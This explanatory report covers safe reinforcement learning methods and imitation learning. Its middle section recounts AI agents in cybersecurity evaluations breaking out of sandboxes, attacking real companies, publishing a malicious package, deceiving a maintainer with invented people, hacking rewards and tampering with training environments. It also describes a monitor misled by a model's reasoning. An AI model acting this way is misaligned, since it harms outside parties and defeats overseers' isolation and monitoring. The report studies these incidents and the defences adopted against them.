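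The set of actions the base policy can produce in a situation is called its support. Many earlier methods penalise the agent for changing how often it takes each action, which also preserves bad habits. Suppose the person used a quick grasp on 10% of attempts and a slow one on 90%. If the agent may shift these shares by at most 20 percentage points, it can use the quick grasp at most 30% of the time. SCORE lets the agent use it every time, because the quick grasp is in the support.

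Yu and colleagues tested SCORE on eight tasks with a real multi-fingered robot hand. The average success rate rose from 37.8% with the base policy to 89.9% with SCORE, while the best alternative reached 59.5%. The robot also finished in 36.8% fewer steps. Its success rate at picking up a credit card rose from 10% to 80%.

Unrestricted training did well in simulation but badly on the real robot. In a ball-pushing task, the policy learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball under the hand. This earned reward under the simulator's contact physics but was unsafe on the robot.

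The proof that SCORE finds the best policy within the support makes two main assumptions. The simulator must correctly rank policies that use only actions possible in reality, and changing how often the agent takes the base policy's actions must never lead it somewhere impossible. The second assumption can fail when danger builds up with repetition, as with the bridge that might collapse at any crossing. If a person crossed it once, the crossing is in the support, and SCORE could learn to cross it repeatedly.

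Possible actions can also be unsafe. If the recordings include a few hard knocks against the table, the base policy may be able to reproduce them. The most successful version of SCORE also relaxes the restriction slightly by adding a small learned correction to each action. SCORE's proof covers this only if the correction is smaller than the safety margin around the recorded actions.

The agent can explore only as widely as the recordings allow. SCORE taught a policy trained on recordings of bottle grasps to pick up a carrot 67% of the time, because some of those grasps were pinches. It failed with a policy trained on cup grasps, none of which were pinches.

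### Testing a policy before it acts

SPiDR and SCORE both change how the agent trains. A company may also want evidence about the policy it is about to deploy, without running it. Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, provides that evidence using only recordings of a baseline policy that is already running safely.

Suppose a delivery robot's baseline policy brakes in front of half of all obstacles and swerves around the other half. In 100 recorded encounters, it has 5 collisions after braking and 10 after swerving. A new policy from the simulator would brake 20% of the time and swerve 80%. Dejavu gives each recording a weight equal to the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the baseline's. The weight is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for braking and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for swerving, so the new policy's estimated collision rate is

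(5 × 0.4 + 10 × 1.6) / 100 = 18%,

compared with 15% for the baseline. The simulator plays no part in this estimate. A bad simulator will produce more policies that fail the test, but it can't make an unsafe one more likely to pass.

The weights multiply over a run. If the robot meets ten obstacles and swerves every time, the run's weight is 1.6^10, or about 110, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore caps the weights, and Tangri and Calliess train each new policy to stay close to the baseline. The method can't test an action the baseline never takes, because there are no recordings of it to reweight.

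An estimate of 18% from 100 encounters could be luck. Dejavu measures the strength of the evidence with an imaginary bet that the true average cost is below the limit. In a simple case, each run costs 0 or 1, the limit is an average of 0.4, and the gambler starts with $1. Each run without a cost multiplies the money by 1.2, and each run with a cost multiplies it by 0.7. If the true average is exactly 0.4, the bet is fair, because

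0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.

If the policy's average cost is above the limit, the gambler loses money on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Seventeen runs in a row without a cost would turn $1 into about $22, which is enough to approve the policy at that level of risk. The company can check the total after every run and stop as soon as it is high enough without invalidating the result, which is not true of many ordinary statistical tests.

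Once a policy passes, it becomes the new baseline and the process starts again. Dejavu divides a fixed total probability of error among all future tests, because if each test had a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, a mistake would become likely after enough tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets 1/2 of the total, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on, so the shares never exceed the total. The full version also passes a successful test's share on to later ones. In the experiments, the total was 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the possibility that the first baseline was unsafe, so the chance of ever deploying a policy that broke the limit was at most 10%.

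This guarantee holds only if costs have a known maximum, the cap on the weights never takes effect, and nobody uses the test recordings to train or choose the policy under test. The runs must also be independent, and the world must not change. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many real systems run without resets and change over time.

The researchers tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 training runs each. A running robot had to obey a speed limit, another robot had to avoid 16 hazards, and an agent had to cross a small frozen lake. Both the "simulator" and the "production" world were computer simulations, and the researchers deliberately made the "simulator" too optimistic.

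Dejavu kept its guarantee on every task and earned more reward than SPiDR, which also stayed within the limits. However, Dejavu could use up to 10 million steps of production data on the larger tasks, and SPiDR used none. An older testing method was safe but hardly improved on its first policy. CPO, which learned directly in the production world, earned the most reward but often broke the limits.

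*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and experimental evidence. SPiDR has a formal guarantee, but it depends on how close the simulators are to reality, which simulation alone can't establish. The evidence for SCORE comes mainly from experiments with a real hand. Dejavu provides statistical evidence about the actual policy in its actual surroundings, so it is the most useful of the three for deciding whether to deploy. A company could train a policy with either of the other methods and then test it with Dejavu.

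### Simulators learned from data

Engineers can write a plasma simulator from the laws of physics, but they don't have equations that describe a cluttered kitchen. Researchers can instead train a learned simulator, or world model, which is a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action. Training it requires recordings of the real world, which someone has to collect safely.

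An early method from DeepMind and Berkeley used a learned simulator to ask people about dangers before the agent met any. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, called it ReQueST. It generates four kinds of imaginary behaviour for a person to label as good, neutral or unsafe:

- behaviour whose reward the agent is most uncertain about
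- behaviour that the agent predicts will earn high reward, which exposes mistakes it might exploit
- behaviour that the agent predicts will earn low reward, which supplies examples of danger
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

The agent learns to predict the labels and enters the real environment only when the person is satisfied with its predictions. In one test, the agent trained in one corner of a map and then started in the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods had never encountered the trap in training and failed 75% of the time.

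These tests used simulated people and a simulator learned from random actions, which would themselves be dangerous on a real machine. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) avoided both in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent's task was to collect three apples in a three-dimensional video-game world. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring this world while trying not to fall off its edge, and others spent 10 hours rating imaginary clips.

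ReQueST's training involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of them were the contractors' mistakes. The ordinary agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case, but it learned to collect all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two. When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall, the ReQueST agent remained about as safe, so it had learned to avoid the edge without any example of going over it.

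This worked because people can see an edge before reaching it. Rahtz and colleagues point out that there is no such warning when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, since the cup is safe until the gripper opens. They also doubt that 20 contractors could safely explore helicopter flight, and say that recordings for aerobatics would have to include the manoeuvres themselves.

Learned simulators are now a large part of robotics research. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes robots that practise skills in these simulators and then perform them on real hardware without further tuning. It also reports that Google's Gemini Robotics team evaluates policies inside Veo, a video-generating model. *Physical Canvas* (2026) adds touch to vision. Its policies try alternatives in imagined interactions, and a second network scores the results, so the policies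 can improve without new robot trials. SOOPER, the budget-tracking algorithm, also learns from simulated runs.

World models' predictions are still unreliable in ways that matter for safety. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes that developers check, before using a world model to assess robots, whether it correctly predicts how policies rank, how often they succeed and what risks they pose in the real world. A model could rank two policies correctly and still make both look safer than they are.

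*DreamTrue* (2026) documents this kind of bias. Standard models tended to show a robot completing its task even when its grasp had failed, which made weak policies look better than they were. The paper's new model reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator. An error of 7 points may be acceptable for choosing the best of several policies, but it is far too large for certifying that a robot drops a patient less than once in 1,000 lifts.

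Short predictions can already help as a last check before a robot moves. In *WAtcher* (2026), a danger detector scored 81.0% on one set of tests when it was given a predicted image of the result of the robot's next action, and 75.6% without it. The score is the average of the detector's accuracy on safe cases and its accuracy on unsafe cases. On real-robot data, the predicted images became blurred after about 0.3 seconds. This might be long enough to detect that a hand is about to hit a shelf, but not that a badly placed cup will fall when somebody closes the cupboard.

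Agents that use computers can often practise on a staging copy of the real software instead of a model of it. The copy responds to commands exactly as the original would, but has no real customers. It has to be isolated from live systems, and in 2026 some AI companies' test environments were not. If nobody can copy a website, a language model can predict which page will follow a click. But if it wrongly predicts that "Delete account" opens a confirmation box, the agent may learn to press the button to see what the box contains.

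### What simulated practice misses

Suppose a real hazard occurs once in 10,000 runs and the simulator doesn't include it. A million simulated runs will contain no accidents caused by it, and domain randomisation won't help, because it varies only what its designers thought to vary. Recordings of real runs may miss the hazard too. The chance that 1,000 baseline runs contain no example of it is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. It takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

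Dejavu's guarantee still holds in this case, but it limits average cost, which can stay low even when a rare disaster is possible. If the designers give the accident a cost of 10,000 points to reflect its seriousness, the range of possible costs becomes so wide that the test needs far more data before it can approve anything.

Training also makes a simulator's errors more harmful than its average accuracy suggests. Suppose 1,000 policies each have a true value of 0.5, and the simulator's estimate of each is off by a random amount, typically 0.1. The policy with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 0.82, only because its estimate has the largest upward error. Reinforcement learning compares far more than 1,000 possibilities, and it can keep refining a behaviour that depends on an error, as it did with the hand that struck the table. More training in the same simulator can therefore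 make a policy look better while making it more dangerous. This is why Tangri and Calliess don't allow the test recordings to influence the choice of policy. If developers kept adjusting a policy until it passed on the same data, they would again be selecting for errors that make the policy look better than it is.

People are especially hard to simulate. Leike and Reddy's article on ReQueST, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), left environments with other agents for future work, and the later apple-collecting world had no other agents either. An agent that writes to customers would need simulated customers, probably played by a language model. These might always answer a fifth reminder politely, while real customers would block the sender after the third. Designers can randomise the simulated customers' patience, but they have to guess the range.

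Real customers also adapt. A phrase that gets replies this month may look like spam once every company's agent uses it, and earlier recordings would then no longer show how customers respond. Recordings also contain no replies to phrases the company has never sent.

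## What happens when the simulated environment is connected to the real world?

Developers train and test language-model agents by trial and error in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching real systems. The developer sets a task, lets the agent try things for minutes or hours, scores the result and wipes the environment. In training, the developer also uses the score to update the agent's policy. Wiping the environment undoes any damage inside the sandbox, but not damage to systems outside it.

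An agent in a sandbox can do real-world harm only if the sandbox isn't isolated and the agent acts unacceptably. Suppose one run in 1,000 has an open internet connection by mistake, and in one run in 100 the agent would do harm if it had a connection. If the two failures are independent, one run in 100,000 does harm, and a company that carries out 10 million runs should expect 100 harmful ones. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because an agent that is stuck on its task is more likely both to find the connection and to misuse it.

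In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents had acted against real companies or people. All of these cases happened in cybersecurity evaluations, not in training runs. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

The Anthropic evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet reachable. The four incidents occurred across seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

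| Model | Runs | How the task went wrong | What the model did to outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It could not find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded and altered the company's user records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It chose a plan that required publishing software | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security firm's database |
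| Internal research model | 1 | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after recognising that the company was real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It disabled its own target by accident, and the command for giving up did not work | Took control of an unrelated party's machine and read one person's private information |

The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times before its run ended.

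Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, including transcripts from reinforcement learning. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but automated searches can miss them. Anthropic's first search, in July, missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident.

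Anthropic built imitations of the incidents to find out how readily its models behave this way. In one, the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of runs. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

These rates are a poor guide to behaviour on the real internet, because the imitations were themselves simulated and an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

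### Hugging Face and the UK tests

Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection that was open by mistake. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of a sandbox with no direct internet access. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. After exploiting a previously unknown flaw to get online, they guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions, and they broke into its production systems to get them.

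According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Agents working on separate tasks left messages for one another on a shared server, so each could build on what others had found. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

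OpenAI could have intervened earlier. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from an ExploitGym run on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a third arrangement, in which the testers deliberately gave the agents internet access to download tools. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

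In the worst incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

### Did the sandbox fail, or the agent?

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models misunderstood their situation and had been told to attack the systems they could reach. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that outside experts saw gaps in security and monitoring as well as in alignment. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity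 Challenges*, puts more emphasis on the agents' conduct and calls it "genie behavior".

By September, Anthropic had revised its account and identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, meaning they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

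OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes a similar change in view. The company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models turning to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

The infrastructure explanation accounts for how Anthropic's models got out, and the company still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But that explanation does not cover what the models did next, since Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Nobody had falsely told AISI's agents that they were offline, and OpenAI's agents had to break through their isolation before they could do anything outside.

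Anthropic tested its revised explanation by replaying parts of the transcripts with small changes. The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest:

- Fresh copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence separately, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers asked the fresh copies directly.
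- At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs of reality raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as before.
- An explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped the original plan every time. In 22% of those replays, though, the model went looking for a simulated way to publish the package.

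Whether Opus 4.7 acted against the real company depended mainly on permission. It did so in about 69% of unaltered replays. A record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed that rate, but a notice forbidding access cut it to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were read-only.

In its July account, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it then described, had stopped on its own. The replays weaken that conclusion, because when they started from the moment the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

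The evidence for biased reasoning and recklessness is therefore good, especially for Mythos 5, but most of it comes from Anthropic studying its own models with automated graders. Attempts to read the models' internal states added only weak evidence. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.

### Why "nothing is real" weakens caution

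The problem here was that an agent could mistake the real world for a simulator, whereas the sim-to-real gap usually causes problems because the real world differs from the simulator.

An agent's tendency to assume it is in a simulation may partly be a reasonable inference from experience. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 environments an agent has met were simulated, and it now sees evidence that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that it is on the real internet are 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulated. Test designers also add realistic details to simulations, so such details are weaker evidence that an environment is real.

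Even if there is only a 9% chance that an agent's actions affect the real world, it should not take an action that would gain 1 point on the task but do 100 points of damage in the real world, because the expected damage is 9 points. In a simulation, the damage never occurs, so an agent that ignores this calculation scores as well as one that follows it, unless the designers penalise the action itself.

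Falsely telling an agent "you have no internet access" makes matters worse, because every working website then looks like part of the simulation. Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. When real security scanners installed the package, the model treated them as a scripted part of the simulation.

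The model's own earlier actions seem to have affected its judgment too. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after it chose its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might. By action 250, only about 15% did, even though it had seen more evidence by then. In one replay, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When a researcher asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% instead of stopping.

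An agent's mistaken belief that it is in a simulation cannot explain every case. Opus 4.7 did not believe its target was simulated, and AISI says it can't yet tell when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

### What carries over to training

During training, a harmful run that earns a high score makes the agent more likely to behave similarly in later runs. An evaluation doesn't change the agent's policy, so the damage is limited to the run itself.

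OpenAI found agents in training trying to get online. On 8 May, one received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get online and failed, but other agents had succeeded by 26 May. In some training tasks, agents earned reward for results they got by tampering with their environment. Agents' attempts to go out of bounds became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

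This is the most direct evidence that exploration in training can teach an agent to test its boundaries, but it comes from OpenAI's own review. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents from training.

Anthropic found no definitive root cause in its own training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour, such as paying with a colleague's credit card, on the grounds that the environment was simulated. The environments really were simulated. The behaviour became less common during training, so training was not obviously rewarding it.

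One plausible partial cause is that Anthropic left some environments out of Mythos 5's training. In these environments, the task is impossible and the agent earns reward only for accepting failure. Early versions of them seemed to make the model lazy, and staff preferred the model trained without them. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these environments averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

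The other candidate is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on environments that allowed cheating. This version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models Anthropic tested did so.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to phrase boundaries as instructions. If somebody leaves a connection open, "You do not have internet access" becomes false and misleads the agent, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. However, agents can become less likely to follow an instruction after a few turns. Anthropic replayed a run of more than 1,800 actions and reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the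 last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that every task has a solution, and AISI is adding similar checks. Giving models an acceptable way to quit also helps. In replays where Anthropic told the research model it could end a broken task without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

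Anthropic suspended cybersecurity evaluations and its higher-risk training environments, and built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI paused all training of the research model and extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and evaluation.

Reading an agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

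Stronger isolation limits what an agent can do when its judgement and the monitors both fail. AISI now requires a specific justification before it gives agents internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company built an offline environment for training and evaluation and had its strongest models attack the environment's boundaries. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. OpenAI was looking for such weaknesses before it resumed training its frontier models.

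## Can expert demonstrations replace exploration?

Isolation limits the damage from trial and error, and expert demonstrations can reduce the number of trials. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a short commentary on the algorithm described next, points out how many trials one demonstration can save. Suppose a task takes ten correct actions in a row, with four choices each time. That makes 4¹⁰ possible sequences, or about a million, and an agent that gets no reward until it finishes may have to try a large share of them. An expert who does the task once shows it the right sequence.

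### Learning a model from a teacher

In 2005, Abbeel and Ng proposed an algorithm that uses demonstrations in place of the exploration they considered too dangerous for a helicopter. It assumes that the designers know the reward function but not how the machine responds to commands.

1. Record a teacher doing the task many times, and average the teacher's scores.
2. Fit a model of the transition probabilities to all the data collected so far.
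3. Compute the policy that would do best if the model were correct.
4. Run that policy on the real machine. If it scores about as well as the teacher, stop. Otherwise, add the new runs to the data and return to step 2.

The agent always runs its best current policy for the task and never takes an action just to learn what that action does.

The proof that this works relies on the agent learning from its failures. Suppose the teacher scores 8 points a run. The data include many of the teacher's runs, so the model is accurate in the states the teacher visits and correctly predicts 8 for the teacher's policy. The agent picks the policy that the model predicts will score highest, so that policy's predicted score must be at least 8. If it actually scores 5, the model must be wrong about states or actions that the teacher rarely tried. The failed runs add data about those states and actions. Each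 one can cause only a limited number of failures before the model of it becomes accurate, so the total number of failures is also limited.

That limit still allows some failures, and the proven figure can be enormous. For example, a world might have ten states and four actions, with ten steps per run and at most 1 point per step. Abbeel and Ng's formula then allows about 16 trillion failed policies for 95% confidence of coming within 1 point of the teacher. Real machines need far fewer. Abbeel and Ng had run many dozens of such policies on their helicopter, and none had deliberately jerked it back and forth as the pilot did before its first crash. But the proof treats a crash as one more informative failure and assumes that the next run can start as usual, so it offers little reassurance when a crash could destroy the only helicopter.

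Step 3, like training in a simulator, tends to favour policies that the model overrates. The commentary raises a related worry about computing an approximate policy from an approximate model, and the question of whether one step could replace both.

### Copying actions or inferring goals

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. It needs neither a model of the environment nor a reward function, and the agent can learn entirely from the recordings, without any trials of its own. Abbeel and Ng noted that this approach had worked in a variety of applications but generally lacked strong performance guarantees.

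Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward the expert is pursuing, then looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. Suppose an expert steers a delivery robot past pedestrians, and the designers assume that the reward is

w × (distance from the pedestrian in metres) − (time taken in seconds).

The expert takes 14 seconds to pass at 3 metres when 10 seconds would have been enough to pass at 1 metre. If each metre of distance is worth w seconds to the expert, this choice makes sense only if 3w − 14 is greater than w − 10, so w must be above 2. The expert also turns down a 20-second route that passes at 4 metres, so w must be below 6. The robot can now use these bounds to choose in a situation that nobody recorded. Given a 10-second route at 2 metres and a 13-second route at 4 metres, it should take the slower one, which is better for any w above 1.5.

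The robot can't learn from the recordings whether one extra metre is worth four extra seconds, because that depends on whether w is above 4. It also has to know where its actions lead before it can use the reward. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method for inferring rewards assumed the robot already knew this. Other methods use a simulator or further trials, and real-world trials bring back the danger of exploration.

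| Method | What the agent learns | What it needs besides recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 apprenticeship algorithm | How the world responds to actions | A reward function and real trials |
| Behaviour cloning | Which action the expert would take | Nothing |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | What the expert is trying to achieve | A model, a simulator or real trials |

### How small errors compound

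A behaviour-cloning agent doesn't act until training is over, which makes the method look like the safest of the three. However, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a cloned policy can do far worse than its accuracy suggests. Unlike an image classifier's mistake, which has no effect on the next photograph, a driving policy's mistake changes what the car sees next.

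Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert visits. A run lasts T steps, and each step can cost between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the extra cost is limited as follows:

1. The chance of at least one disagreement during a run is at most T × ε = 0.1.
2. Until the first disagreement, the agent is in situations the expert visits.
3. After it, the agent may be somewhere the expert never went, where its training is no guide. In the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, up to T = 100.
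4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most 0.1 × 100 = 10.

In general, the limit is T²ε. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, it would be only Tε, or 0.1. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the limit from 10 to 40. The worst case reaches T²ε only if the mistakes come at the very start. If they are spread evenly over the run, it is about half as large.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example of this growth, in which a program writes a sequence of zeros and ones by working out each symbol from the one before. Suppose the program is wrong 0.1% of the time when the previous symbol is correct. Once it writes a wrong symbol, every symbol after it is wrong too, until another mistake cancels the first. Over 100 symbols, the paper's formula gives an average of about 4.7 errors, compared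 with 0.1 if mistakes did not carry forward.

A cloned policy can learn to rely on its own previous action, so that one mistake leads to more. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a car that learns to stop at yellow lights from recordings that include the driver's previous action. If the driver changes between accelerating and braking once in 200 decisions, a policy that repeats the last action is right 99.5% of the time on the recordings, but on the road it would never begin to brake. If a more capable policy also relies heavily on the previous action, braking once by mistake makes it keep braking.

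### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the situations the learner itself gets into.

1. Train a first policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let that policy run, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each one.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

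With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about u × T × ε, plus a constant. Here ε measures disagreement in the situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can always repair a mistake at a cost of 2, the main term is 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2, compared with 10 for behaviour cloning. But if a mistake can wreck the car, which is the kind of mistake that matters most for safety, the expert takes over too late to help. In that case u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's.

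Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that steers badly falls off. A human player supplied the correct steering. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more recorded laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to get back from the edge. After five one-lap rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it didn't fall at all.

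The kart did fall during the earlier rounds, and the game put it back in the middle of the track each time. Using DAgger on a real car would mean letting a half-trained policy drive it into the situations that the expert then labels. The expert can reduce the risk by driving part of the time. In the same researchers' tests on a Super Mario game, the best version gave the expert control for half of the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on. This also improved the data, because early policies spent much of their time stuck in one place when they had full control.

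Labelling is hard work for a person. Spencer and colleagues point out that a human may have to supply split-second controls for a machine that does not respond to them. For example, a driver might have to turn a steering wheel that has no effect while the car drifts towards a ditch.

Standard DAgger also treats all disagreements with the expert alike, whether they lead to a scratch or a crash. AggreVaTe, an extension in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), lets the learner drive until a random moment, tries one action, and hands control to the expert for the rest of the run. The total penalty from that moment on shows how serious a mistake the action was. This helps the learner avoid the most serious mistakes, but AggreVaTe gets the information by exploring, and some of the actions it tries will be bad. Both methods consult the expert on a schedule,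 whereas the agents in a later section decide when to ask.

### When actions are discrete

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reports that newer theory is more encouraging than the T²ε bound for discrete actions, such as chess moves or words, which either match the expert's choice or don't. Work from 2024 shows that longer tasks may not hurt performance at all if the learner trains with log-loss, the standard training objective for language models. Log-loss penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice, so near-certainty about a wrong action brings a very large penalty.

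The improvement comes from counting mistakes per run instead of per step. A longer recording contains more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as runs get longer. If a policy departs from the expert in 1% of runs, it loses on average at most 1% of the largest possible total reward, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

This result makes behaviour cloning more attractive for software agents, whose commands consist of discrete symbols. But even a rare departure from the expert's behaviour could do harm, for example by deleting a database.

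### When actions are continuous

A steering angle can take any value, so a learner almost never matches the expert exactly. If the expert turns the wheel by 3 degrees and the learner by 3.01, that counts as a mistake if only exact matches are correct. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can get arbitrarily close to an expert's continuous actions and still have an error rate of 100% by this measure. The reassuring results for chess moves and words therefore don't apply to continuous actions. The learner's performance depends instead on whether tiny errors shrink or grow as the run continues.

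Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in an unstable system, where disturbances can grow unless corrected, no method that uses only the expert's recordings can rule out exponential growth in error. For any such method, there is a system in which the error at least doubles with each step, up to a ceiling. An initial error of one millionth would pass 1 after 20 steps. Collecting enough extra recordings to cut the initial error tenfold would delay this by only three or four steps. The result covers behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings labelled with rewards. It also covers inverse reinforcement learning, unless the agent gets further access to the environment.

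The proof compares systems that look identical in the recordings but need different corrections. For example, a car's distance from the centre of its lane might grow by 50% at every step unless the driver corrects it, and the steering might be connected normally or backwards. An expert who knows which keeps the car exactly in the centre and never has to turn the wheel, so the recordings show a straight line in both cases.

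A learner trained on expert driving demonstrations will eventually be slightly off centre, perhaps by a millimetre. If it applies the right correction for normal steering, the error disappears when the steering is normal. If the steering is reversed, the same correction triples the error at every step, and after ten steps the car is 59 metres off centre. No fixed rule that steers in proportion to the distance from the centre is safe in both cases, because any change that slows the error's growth in one case speeds it up in the other.

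A learner with a memory could turn the wheel a little, watch what happens and correct itself. That works in a system this simple, but it is a form of exploration. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even policies with memory can't avoid exponential growth in the worst case if describing the system takes enough separate quantities. The number needed grows only slowly with the length of the run.

Knowing how the system responds does help. If the designers knew how the steering was connected, they could rule out every policy that makes errors grow. The theorem therefore doesn't show that methods combining demonstrations with a good simulator must fail.

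A learner's errors can compound even in a stable system. Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems in which every disturbance dies away by itself and the expert preserves this stability, yet a learner's error can grow by 5% a step, or about 130-fold over 100 steps. This result applies only to "simple" policies, which react smoothly to the current state, have no memory and add the same amount of randomness everywhere, but many ordinary cloned policies fit that description.

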